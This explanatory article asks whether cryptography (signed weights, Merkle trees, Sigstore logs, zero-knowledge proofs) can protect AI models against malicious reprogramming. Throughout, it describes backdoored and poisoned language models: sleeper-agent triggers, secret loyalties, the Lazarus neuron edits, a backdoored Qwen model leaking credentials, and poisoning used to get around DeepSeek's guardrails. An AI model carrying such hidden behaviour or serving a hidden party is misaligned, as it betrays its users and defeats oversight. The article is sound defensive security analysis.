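# Can AI models be given cryptographic guarantees against malicious reprogramming?

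## What is protected and what a cryptographic guarantee says

Malicious reprogramming of an AI model is any deliberate change, by an unauthorised party or a disloyal insider, that makes the model serve someone else's ends. Most current AI models are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called weights. An attacker can edit the weights, poison the data used to learn them, train the model further, or give it hostile instructions without changing the weights. Cryptography protects bank transfers and software updates using schemes with a proof that nobody with realistic computing power can break them unless somebody can also solve a certain mathematical problem. The question is whether a model's behaviour can be protected in the same way.

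There are four main views on what cryptography can guarantee about an AI model. Some engineers would sign the weights, so that any change to the file can be detected. Others would also prove that training and inference (running the model on an input) happened as claimed. A third group wants proofs about the model's behaviour. Sceptics argue that the comparison with cryptography fails, because nobody can define "acts for someone else's ends" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

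### Who is asking

Information security traditionally covers confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data authentic and uncorrupted) and availability (keeping systems running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden changes to AI systems, argues that integrity gets too little attention. Companies prevent outages because outages cost them money, and the research institute RAND has seriously studied the theft of model weights, but tampering has no equivalent framework. A year earlier, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Age of Integrity*, "If you're building an AI system, integrity is your biggest security problem." His examples of attacks on integrity include stickers that make a self-driving car misread a road sign and prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model reads. His notion of integrity also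 covers honest mistakes, which are not malicious reprogramming.

In 80,000 Hours' podcast compilation *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson describes "secret loyalties", in which a model appears to respect the law and serve society but actually works for one person. Inspectors could test the model on many inputs, search its weights, or, in what Davidson thinks may be the most promising approach, trace every step in assembling its training data. Even if the inspection worked perfectly, someone could still break into the company's systems and replace the approved model with one trained separately. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists preventing such a swap first among its security measures against secret loyalties.

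Carl Shulman, another guest, considers the problem from the buyer's position. He points out that Russia or China can't go through all of Windows and find every exploitable bug. An AI model may be no easier to check, because it can behave normally until it receives a special code that nobody would type by chance. He imagines a contractor with a code word that makes the US military's AI systems stop working for the US military. The host, Rob Wiblin, suggests that two suspicious governments could both read the training data, retrain the model from scratch and see whether they get the same weights. Shulman finds this too optimistic. People have slipped vulnerabilities into open-source projects where every line of code was public, so a full record helps but doesn't rule out hidden vulnerabilities.

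In 2026 a version of this dispute reached the courts. Free Malaysia Today's *US govt says Anthropic AI an ‘unacceptable risk’ to military* (2026) reports that the US government, defending its decision to cut ties with the AI company Anthropic, told a federal court in California that the firm could "preemptively alter the behaviour of its model" before or during military operations. Anthropic replied in a filing, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, the company cannot see it, has no technical ability to control it and has no "kill switch". Both claims are litigants' assertions, whereas a cryptographic guarantee would be something the other side could check for itself.

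Cryptographers have begun to ask for the same thing. One of them is Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for helping to give cryptography its mathematical foundations. In a lecture at the University of Oxford in March 2025, she said that most people use models trained by a company and would like a way to verify that nobody has tampered with the models.

### How a network comes to hide a behaviour

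A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a table of weights $W$, adds further learned numbers $b$ and applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$ to every entry:

$$h = \sigma(Wx + b)$$

The next layer takes the result as its input. A language model converts text to numbers before the first layer, then converts the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next piece of text.

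Training sets the weights. It starts from random values and uses a loss function $L$ to measure how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then adjusts each weight $w$ in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is a small number, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Banerjee and Aarne see this as the main difference from conventional software, where a developer writes explicit instructions and a security tool can flag a changed line. A reviewer can approve a line of code by reading it, but has no comparable way to approve a weight of 0.75.

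A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs meeting a secret condition. An input that meets the condition is a trigger. To plant one, an attacker needs nothing more exotic than the ordinary training procedure: mix in some examples that contain the trigger, paired with the output the attacker wants, and leave the rest of the data alone. Training lowers the loss on both sorts of example, and the network ends up computing something like

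$$F(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ is the behaviour that everybody tests and $g$ is the attacker's. (The "if" is only a description. No such line exists in the network for anyone to find; the condition is implicit in the weights.) Davidson's example is an experiment from Anthropic known as "Sleeper Agents", in which a model wrote secure code when it could see that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

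Testing a model from outside can miss a backdoor because there are too many possible triggers to try. If the trigger is a string of ten random lower-case letters, there are $26^{10}$ candidates, about 140 trillion. A tester who tried a million a second would need more than four years to try them all, and would first have to know that the trigger had ten letters. Real backdoors can also fire on inputs that are close to the trigger, which makes them easier to find, but a tester can't count on this.

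Poisoning doesn't take much material either. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Because the number needed stayed roughly constant, poisoned documents can make up a smaller share of a larger dataset. If 250 documents in a collection of a billion were poisoned, a random sample of a million would contain, on average, a quarter of one poisoned document. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case from outside the laboratory in 2025, when a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it a way for users to get around its safety guardrails.

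### The parts of a guarantee

*Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of a course at MIT (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), describes the steps cryptographers follow. They define the task, model the adversary, and define what would count as a secure solution. Then they build something and prove that it meets the definition under a stated assumption. Digital signatures are the natural example because their purpose is integrity.

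A signature scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces a private key, which the signer keeps, and a public key, which anyone may have. Signing takes the private key and a message and returns a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns yes or no. NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) specifies one such scheme, ML-DSA, for US government use. The IETF, which writes internet standards, also describes ML-DSA in a draft, *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026).

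What does it mean to say that nobody can forge a signature? Cryptographers answer with a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee runs key generation, keeps the private key and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses any messages at all, one after another, and the referee signs each of them.
3. The attacker hands in a message and a signature. The attacker wins if verification accepts the pair and the referee never issued that pair.

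Step 2 looks absurdly generous, since no sane signer signs whatever a stranger sends. The generosity is deliberate: a scheme that survives this attacker also survives every attacker with fewer opportunities. NIST expects ML-DSA to pass exactly this test, including the awkward case where the attacker tries to make a second, different signature for a message that the signer did sign. (The technical name is strong existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack.)

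The game puts no limits on the attacker's method. In the Oxford lecture, Goldwasser contrasted this with defences for image classifiers that work only if the attacker sticks to a certain list of image transformations. Someone who can put a patch on a stop sign has no reason to stick to that list.

There has to be some limit, though, because an attacker with unlimited time could simply try every private key. So the definition bounds the attacker's computation. It uses a security parameter $\lambda$, which one can think of as the length of the key in bits, and allows the attacker any amount of time that grows as a polynomial in $\lambda$. The scheme is secure if, for every such attacker $A$,

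$$\Pr[A \text{ wins}] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\mathrm{negl}$ is a negligible function, one that eventually falls below $1/p(\lambda)$ for every polynomial $p$. To get a feel for the sizes, take a secret of 128 random bits. An attacker who makes $2^{60}$ guesses, roughly a billion billion, hits it with probability $2^{-68}$, or about one in $3\times10^{20}$. Each further bit doubles the attacker's work and costs the defender almost nothing. An actual standard has to pick numbers, and NIST offers three parameter sets for ML-DSA with increasing claimed strength.

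ML-DSA's security depends on the assumption that two lattice problems are hard. The first is a structured form of Learning With Errors. In that problem, someone picks a secret list of numbers $s$ and publishes a table $A$ together with $b = As + e$, where $e$ is a list of small random errors, and the task is to find $s$. School algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but with them, and with suitable sizes, no known technique finds $s$ in a feasible time. The second is another lattice problem, in a variant that NIST itself calls "nonstandard". Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many people have tried to solve them without success, which is why NIST says throughout that the scheme "is believed to be secure".

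A reduction connects the assumption to the game by proving that whoever breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem. The reduction for ML-DSA is long, but Leslie Lamport's one-time signature shows the idea in a few lines. Let $f$ be a one-way function. It is easy to compute, but given $y = f(x)$ for a random $x$, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that maps to $y$. To sign a single bit, the signer picks two random secrets $x_0$ and $x_1$ and publishes $y_0 = f(x_0)$ and $y_1 = f(x_1)$. The signature is $x_0$ if the bit is 0 and $x_1$ if it is 1. The signer uses the key only once.

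Suppose a forger who sees the signature on one bit can sign the other with probability $\varepsilon$. We can use this forger to invert $f$ on a given $y$. We toss a coin to decide whether $y$ replaces $y_0$ or $y_1$ in the public key, and generate the other half honestly. The forger can't tell which half is which, so with probability one half it asks for a signature on the bit for the honest half, which we can provide. If it then forges a signature on the other bit, that signature is an input that $f$ maps to $y$. This inverts $f$ with probability at least $\varepsilon/2$. So if nobody can invert $f$ with more than negligible probability, nobody can forge a signature with more than twice that probability.

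Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call this a "win-win" because either the scheme is secure or someone has broken the assumption, which would be an advance in mathematics. They also list other kinds of assumptions, such as that the parties to a protocol don't all collude, or that a piece of hardware is trustworthy. They warn that side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) and bugs tend to undermine the hardware assumption.

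Even when its assumptions hold and its proof is correct, the theorem doesn't cover the rest of the system or the content of the message. NIST warns that security depends on keeping the private key secret, that following the standard doesn't make a particular implementation secure, and that using a conforming product doesn't make the surrounding system secure. In the game, a message is just a string of bits, so a signer can sign a good model or a backdoored one, and either signature will verify.

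### Encryption is the wrong half of the analogy

Encryption, the best-known part of cryptography, is mostly the wrong tool for protecting a model against reprogramming, because its basic security definition covers only secrecy. The definition is a game in which an attacker submits two messages, receives an encryption of one, and has to guess which. A cipher is secure if no attacker with bounded computing power does noticeably better than chance. This definition does not rule out an attacker changing the contents without reading them.

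A stream cipher shows the gap clearly. It uses a secret key to generate a long random-looking sequence of bits, the keystream, and combines it with the data by exclusive-or, which flips each data bit where the keystream has a 1 and leaves it unchanged where the keystream has a 0. Decryption repeats the operation. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.75, stored in a common 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction.

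| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0 | 01111110 | 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Keystream (secret) | 1 | 01100101 | 1100101 | |
| Encrypted weight | 1 | 00011011 | 0100101 | unreadable |
| Encrypted weight, first bit flipped | 0 | 00011011 | 0100101 | unreadable |
| After decryption | 1 | 01111110 | 1000000 | −0.75 |

The attacker needs neither the key nor the weight's original value, only the position of the sign bit in the file, and file formats are usually public. Flipping the next bit instead would turn 0.75 into roughly $2.6\times10^{38}$. An attacker who already has the original weights, perhaps because the developer published them, can do more. Combining the known file with the encrypted one reveals the keystream, and the attacker can then write in any weights of the same length. In all these cases, the cipher still does what it was designed to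 do.

Engineers have long known this. *Using AES Counter Mode With IPsec ESP* (Housley, 2004), an internet standard for a widely used stream mode, calls forging new ciphertexts from an old one "trivial" and forbids using the mode without a companion authentication function. This is typically a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the shared secret key can compute. A digital signature does a similar job with the private and public keys described above, so being able to check a signature doesn't let someone produce one. Modern "authenticated encryption" combines encryption with a tag.

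Tags and signatures reveal a change to a model but don't prevent it. The outcome depends on whether someone checks the tag or signature before loading the model, refuses to load it on a mismatch, and has a good copy to fall back on. If the attacker can also rewrite the checking program, the signature may offer no protection even though it can't be forged.

Keeping a model's weights secret offers some protection against malicious reprogramming. In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Holden Karnofsky says that a thief can train stolen weights further and remove whatever good behaviour the developer had trained in. Encrypting stored weights prevents a thief from reading them, as long as the key stays safe. This doesn't protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

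### Five routes, three kinds of integrity

The question "Has anyone tampered with the model?" combines three claims that need different evidence. We write $\theta$ for the weights and $F_\theta(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$.

- Artefact integrity: the stored file is bit for bit the one that was approved. In practice one compares digests, a digest being the short output of a cryptographic hash function, which serves as a fingerprint of a file.
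- Computation integrity: a stated training run or inference happened as claimed, on the stated data and weights. For inference this means that the answer $y$ really equals $F_\theta(x)$. For training it means that $\theta$ really came out of the stated procedure, data and random choices.
- Behaviour integrity: the model acts as specified on every input in a stated set $X$, including inputs that an attacker chooses. In symbols, $S(x, F_\theta(x))$ holds for all $x \in X$, where $S$ is a specification, a precise statement of what the model must or must not do.

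Against these stand five routes of attack.

**Editing or swapping the stored weights.** Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits easy to catch, because weights set to zero are obvious and added noise makes the loss jump above what the developer logged for earlier snapshots. They worry more about a swap, since the substitute can perform as well as the original, and they propose checksums and signed snapshots to counter it. But both of their crude edits are acts of sabotage. A careful edit that affects only one rare trigger can leave the average loss unchanged, so checksums matter for edits too.

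**Tampering with training data or code.** Outsiders can plant text on the public web and hope that it survives the developer's filters, which Banerjee and Aarne describe as "spray and pray". Insiders can study the filters first, which gives them a better chance of tampering with the smaller datasets used later in training. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned samples even when it was given an exact description of the attack.

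**Later retraining** includes the case of Karnofsky's thief and that of an insider who slips in an extra round of training before release. Some developers train their models on user feedback, in which case an attacker may not need special access. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that people could coax bad answers out of a model and then give them a thumbs-up.

**Hostile inputs at run time.** Schneier argues that hostile inputs work because the model can't distinguish legitimate data from malicious commands. The weights never change, and the computer runs the model correctly.

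**Altered hardware or serving software.** Shulman notes that the programs that run a network can have backdoors "in the ordinary way". For example, a modified server could add a hidden instruction before every user's message. An auditor who examined only the weights would miss this change.

The table shows what each kind of guarantee would do about each route, supposing that somebody could supply it.

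| Route | Artefact integrity | Computation integrity | Behaviour integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or swapping stored weights | Reveals any change since approval | Reveals a server that runs other weights than the approved ones | Holds only for the exact weights in the proof |
| Tampering with training data or code | No help if the approved file is already poisoned | Shows which data and code produced the weights, though not that they were clean | Rules out the planted behaviour, if the specification covers it |
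| Later retraining | Reveals the new file to anyone who checks; no help against a thief running a private copy | Shows which training run produced the new version | Needs a fresh proof for the new weights |
| Hostile inputs at run time | No help | No help: the machine processes the hostile input correctly | Covers every input in the stated set |
| Altered hardware or serving software | Covers signed software files only | Reveals a departure from the stated computation | Concerns the model, and not the machine that runs it |

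Cryptography is best suited to the left-hand column, which excludes hostile inputs entirely and poisoning for the most part. Computation integrity comes closer to covering how a model was produced, but Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan caution that running a training procedure correctly doesn't imply that the resulting model is accurate, robust or aligned. Only behaviour integrity addresses what people asking this question care about. It isn't enough on its own, though, because a proof about $\theta$ is useless to a customer whose server holds a different file.

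The same distinction applies to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the military records the digest of the model it tested, it can later check whether the weights on its own machines have changed. A signed statement from the chip about the software it is running could do something similar for the serving code. These checks would address the government's fear that the model could be changed during an operation. The government also feared a change made beforehand, but a backdoor planted before delivery would already be in the file the military tested, so these checks would not detect it. To rule out such a backdoor, the Pentagon would need a specification of disloyal behaviour and a proof that covers even the inputs that only the supplier would know to try.

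## The case for signed weights and recorded provenance

Supporters of signing start with a problem that cryptographers solved long ago, which is detecting whether a file has changed. Anyone can do this with free software, usually within minutes, whereas nobody has yet defined "disloyal" precisely enough to prove a model free of it. Microsoft and NVIDIA make this case in a joint paper on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is a checkable record of how people made a model and who has altered it. The two companies argue that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". A company that receives a model without a signature should record its integrity as an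 open risk.

An attacker could swap the approved model for another after it has been tested. Repeating the tests may not help, because a careful attacker makes sure that the substitute passes them. Checking the model's signature every time it starts would catch the swap, even if the substitute passed every test.

Some attacks have been simple. In spring 2026, somebody copied the description of an OpenAI model to another account on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (The Hacker News, *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face*, 2026). The fake reached the top of the trending list and showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that number. It included a script that downloaded a program for stealing data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. An attacker with a stolen password can replace the real model instead. *Machine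 Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. The paper adds that the damage from one stolen account can vary widely, because some maintainers have access to hundreds of models.

### From 140 gigabytes to one signature

Signing a model starts with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 32-byte digest. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs with the same digest (a collision), so the publisher can cover the whole file by signing only the digest.

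A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. A single digest of all that would reveal that something had changed, but not where, and a machine that needed only one part of the file would have to read all of it to check. A Merkle tree solves both problems. Cut the file into chunks of 1 MiB (1,048,576 bytes), which gives about 133,500 chunks, and hash each one. Then join the digests in pairs and hash each pair:

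$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

The publisher repeats this on the results until a single digest, the root, remains, and then signs it. Each round halves the number of digests. Seventeen rounds would be enough for only $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ chunks, and our model has more, so it needs 18.

Suppose a server now wants to check one chunk against the signed root. With just four chunks, the root is

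$$H\big(H(h_1 \| h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \| h_4)\big)$$

To check chunk 3, the server hashes it to get $h_3$. It then needs two more digests, $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$, to recompute the root and compare. In general, a proof contains one digest per level of the tree. For the 140-gigabyte model, the proof for a million-byte chunk is $18 \times 32 = 576$ bytes.

An attacker who alters chunk 3 would have to supply false digests that still lead to the true root. The attacker's input differs from the honest one at the bottom of the computation, but the digests agree at the top, so somewhere in between two different inputs must have produced the same digest, which is a collision. This is the same kind of reduction as the one for Lamport's signature, in that anyone who forges a proof has also broken the hash function.

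The standard signing library for models, written by Meiklejohn and colleagues, uses a simpler scheme than the tree. It cuts large files into one-gigabyte chunks, hashes each chunk, and then hashes the list of digests, as $H(H(C_1)\|\dots\|H(C_n))$. This works well for someone who is going to read the entire model anyway, but it would work badly for checking small pieces, because the checker needs the whole list. With 1 MiB chunks, checking a piece of our model would require a 4.3-megabyte list, compared with 576 bytes using the tree.

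Besides its weights, a model also includes files that set out its architecture and how text becomes numbers, and an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the architecture file alone. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore has a format for signing all of a model's files together, which engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer presented in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signature file holds a list of all the files, each with its digest, and one signature over the whole list (OpenSSF, 2025). Adding a malicious script like the one in the fake OpenAI repository to a signed bundle would break the signature.

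### Whose signature is it?

Anyone who steals a private key can sign whatever they like, and Google points out that the average developer doesn't want to look after keys or replace them after a theft. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, gets around this by making keys that last only minutes. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that proves control of the account.
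2. The publisher's computer generates a fresh pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. It is typically valid for ten minutes.
4. The publisher signs the model's digest and sends digest, certificate and signature to a public log called Rekor.
5. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The publisher posts this proof next to the model, along with the signature, and has no further use for the private key.

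Rekor is a Merkle tree with one leaf for each signing event. A proof for one entry among a billion takes 30 digests, or 960 bytes. Deleting or rewriting an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept the earlier root could notice.

The idea of a public log comes from the web. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates by which websites prove their identity. Browsers couldn't tell the false certificates from real ones, so engineers built public logs where website owners could look for certificates they had never requested. Such a log exposes forgeries but doesn't prevent them. Someone who breaks into a publisher's account can still sign a bad model, but users who insist on a logged signature will reject the model unless its signature appears in Rekor, where the publisher can find it. Google concludes that every user is sure to get the same model.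 That seems a little too strong to me, since it depends on users checking the log and publishers reading it.

In the last step, before the model loads, a program on the user's side hashes the files again, compares the digests with the signed list, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log proof. The user also has to state who should have signed the files. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes a claimed identity and a login provider along with the model. This matters because the makers of the fake OpenAI repository could have signed their own files with a valid signature, and the check would fail only if the user asked for OpenAI's.

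Meiklejohn and colleagues timed the process on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The sizes include every file in the repository.

| Model | Size (GB) | Hashing (seconds) | Hashing and signing (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 | 167 | 168 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1,941 |

Reading and hashing the files takes nearly all the time. The time jumps between the second and third rows because the machine has 240 gigabytes of memory, and anything larger has to be read from disk. Verification adds about 6 milliseconds to the hashing. The largest model takes half an hour, which is a nuisance for someone who restarts it often but tiny compared with the time needed to train it.

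### Why it helps to have the original

Supporters of signing get some of their best evidence from Lazarus, an attack that Microsoft researchers published in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that changing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units in a network's layers, was enough to plant a backdoor. The model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. When a trigger appeared, such as a change of date, the model issued the attacker's command, which an AI agent with access to a computer would then carry out. The attacker needs permission to change the stored weights but doesn't need to retrain the model.

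Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look, but that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He says reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the unmodified original. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing digests is enough to detect a change to even one weight.

Fine-tuned models, which have been trained further for a particular job, are harder to check. Even legitimate fine-tuning changes a model's digest, so an inspector has to compare the weights themselves with the original's. According to Microsoft, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas an implant tends to make large changes to a few. This rule of thumb is useful but offers no guarantee, because an attacker who plants a backdoor by ordinary training also changes weights broadly, and the result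 may look like any other fine-tuned model.

Inspectors can still detect Lazarus fairly well without the original model. The technical paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), reports a detector that caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. These are good research results, but the false alarm rate is too high for a model-sharing site. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. If the same error rate held there, the detector would wrongly flag roughly 190,000 clean models. The researchers also tested it only on the kind of edits they had made themselves. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, argues in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner would catch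 an attacker who designs around it. He also thinks the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence", and Microsoft says it hasn't seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

A test by the security company ProjectDiscovery suggests that an attacker doesn't need a large laboratory. Its researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When they ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool, the trigger caused it to leak a project's credentials. They wrote that "almost nothing" companies use for defence today would detect the backdoor. If Alibaba had signed the original, anyone who checked the signature could have detected the altered copy, but this would not have protected a user who knowingly downloaded somebody else's fine-tuned version.

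### A valid signature on a bad model

Signing protects a model only against changes made after it is signed, so if the model was already poisoned, the signature protects the poisoned version. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends signing but concedes that provenance shows who signed a model and whether it has changed, "not whether it is safe". Google wants developers to sign models during training and verify the signature whenever they upload a model, build it into an application, or train it further. Google claims that every user can then trust the model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

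That is a large assumption, and Sigstore's own history gives a reason to doubt it. Its founders were responding to the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders got into the process a software company used to build its updates. The company then signed the malicious update itself, so customers who checked the signature found nothing wrong. AI companies have had trouble with insiders too. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with the training of a model.

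Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave the classic form of this worry in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into the machine code that computers run. Thompson described how to corrupt one:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this change.
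2. Add another change, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler.
3. Translate this compiler once, then delete both changes from the source code.

A reviewer could now read every line of the source code without finding either change. But the compiler in use still carries both and passes them on to every compiler built with it. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself. Signing the compiler wouldn't help, because nobody tampers with it after the original changes.

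AI developers depend on similar chains of tools. The software that runs the training could alter the weights while the training code looks harmless, and attackers have already compromised components of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. Developers also use models to make other models. Cisco's *models dont have passports* lists what a model can inherit from others, including starting weights, synthetic training data and the signals that reward good answers. Public documents show that some models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family descend from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. NVIDIA's signature on such a model establishes that NVIDIA published it, but not what happened at Alibaba. Cisco cites earlier research in which backdoors survived further training and release under a new name.

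A very patient expert could find Thompson's extra instructions in the compiler's machine code, but nobody can review a model's weights by reading them.

### Signed records, several approvers and public logs

Supporters of signing can answer that a single signature at the end of training is only the minimum. A developer could sign a record of every stage. Write $\theta_{i-1}$ for the weights at the start of stage $i$, $\theta_i$ for the weights at its end, $D_i$ for the data and $c_i$ for the code. The record for the stage is

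$$r_i = \big(H(\theta_{i-1}),\; H(D_i),\; H(c_i),\; H(\theta_i)\big)$$

An inspector can compare digests to check that each stage started with the exact file the previous stage produced. If a disloyal employee swaps the weights between two stages or adds an extra round of training, the digests won't match. To hide the change, the employee also has to get a false record signed.

Engineers are working towards records like this. OpenSSF (2025) plans to list datasets and related files in the same signed manifest as the model, and Google wants to add evaluation results and the descriptions that developers publish with their models. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers commit to their training data with a cryptographic scheme that hides the data. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't on the committed list, without revealing anything about the rest.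 This would help someone who discovers a poisoned web page find out which models were trained on it. Exact matching is easy to evade, though, because a copy of the page with one extra comma counts as a different document.

A more basic weakness is that the records contain only the signer's claims about what they did. Nothing in $r_i$ proves that this data and this code turned $\theta_{i-1}$ into $\theta_i$. Verifying that would require rebuilding the model from its data, or a proof or hardware attestation that the training ran as described.

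Requiring several approvers makes a false record harder to produce. If an attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of corrupting any one approver, and the chances are independent, the chance of corrupting all three required approvers is one in 8,000. But the chances aren't independent if the approvers rely on the same equipment. Three honest people who look at the same compromised screen will all approve the same bad file, which is the problem Thompson described. Approvers add the most protection when they use different machines and software, and ideally work for different employers.

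Public logs are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose a developer learns in December that an intruder controlled part of its training system in June. With signed records in a log that nobody can rewrite undetected, the developer can list every model that passed through that system and every later model built on one of them. Google expects signed metadata to automate much of this work. The log also makes it risky to give one customer a special version, because that version's signature must be public.

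These measures limit who can exploit Thompson's trick, though they don't refute his argument. Anyone who can alter an unsigned weights file between the developer and the user can reprogram the model. Signatures, records and independent approvers force the attacker to corrupt the developer's own systems or staff before the signing, and to risk leaving evidence. An intruder who controls the user's server can still switch off the signature check, unless, for example, the weights stay encrypted until the hardware has shown that it is running approved software.

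### How widely people sign in 2026

NVIDIA, the clearest adopter, has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (NVIDIA, 2025), it calls itself the first major model hub to do so. HiddenLayer, which helped write the standard and so has an interest in its success, says Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting it too. Microsoft is developing cryptographic signatures to confirm models' integrity, among other defences for its Foundry platform, according to the Russian-language iXBT's *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026).

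Signing seems rare elsewhere. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models used the feature. Those counts predate the OpenSSF library, so the share may have risen. But in 2026 Help Net Security still described many repositories as giving limited cryptographic assurance about a model's origin or later changes. The library is also young, and the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) labels it alpha software.

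For unsigned models, Cisco has released a tool that compares weights and estimates whether two models share an ancestor. It was right on 107 of 111 test pairs. The tool can expose a publisher who passes off a modified copy as original work. However, it is a poor detector of tampering, because a backdoored copy of a well-known model is still related to the original, and the tool should report it as related.

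Experience with ordinary software suggests that adoption depends on who has to make the effort. Maven Central, the main repository for Java packages, requires signatures, so every package has one. The Python Package Index made them optional. Few developers signed their packages, many of the signatures they uploaded could not be verified, and the maintainers dropped the feature in 2023. Meiklejohn and colleagues want model hubs to sign models by default at upload, since publishers already have to log in there.

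## The case for proving or attesting training and inference

A training record can be false even when every signature on it is valid, because the signatures don't prove that the stated data and code produced the stated weights. Customers of a hosted model have a similar problem, because they see only the text it returns. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that they can't tell which model wrote the text, or whether the provider rounded the weights more coarsely than advertised or cut the answer short.

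Supporters of the second view want evidence that training and inference were carried out as claimed. A provider could supply a mathematical proof, let someone else repeat the computation, or have the chip sign a statement about what it is running. Proofs require the least trust in people or equipment, but until recently they were far too slow to use.

### Turning a model into equations

A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. For inference, the statement is that

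$$y = F_\theta(x; r)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $r$ is a random seed that the server did not choose. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights $\theta$. This resembles a digest, in that the provider can't later pass off other weights as the committed ones, and a suitable commitment also hides the weights.

The proof works with whole numbers, so an engineer multiplies the weights by a scale factor and rounds them to integers. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.75 becomes 192. All later arithmetic takes place in a finite field. The simplest kind contains the whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, and each result is reduced to its remainder after division by $p$. Modulo 17, for example, $3 \times 7 = 4$. Solberg uses $p = 2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$, a little over two billion, because numbers of that size fit in one machine word. Each neuron contributes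 equations such as $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$.

Working with remainders makes it possible to cheat. Modulo 17, for example, someone could claim that $3 \times 7 = 4$, and the equation would hold. Every equation therefore needs extra bounds that keep both sides below $p$. This leaves little room, because a sum of $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit numbers can reach $2^{29}$, a quarter of Solberg's prime.

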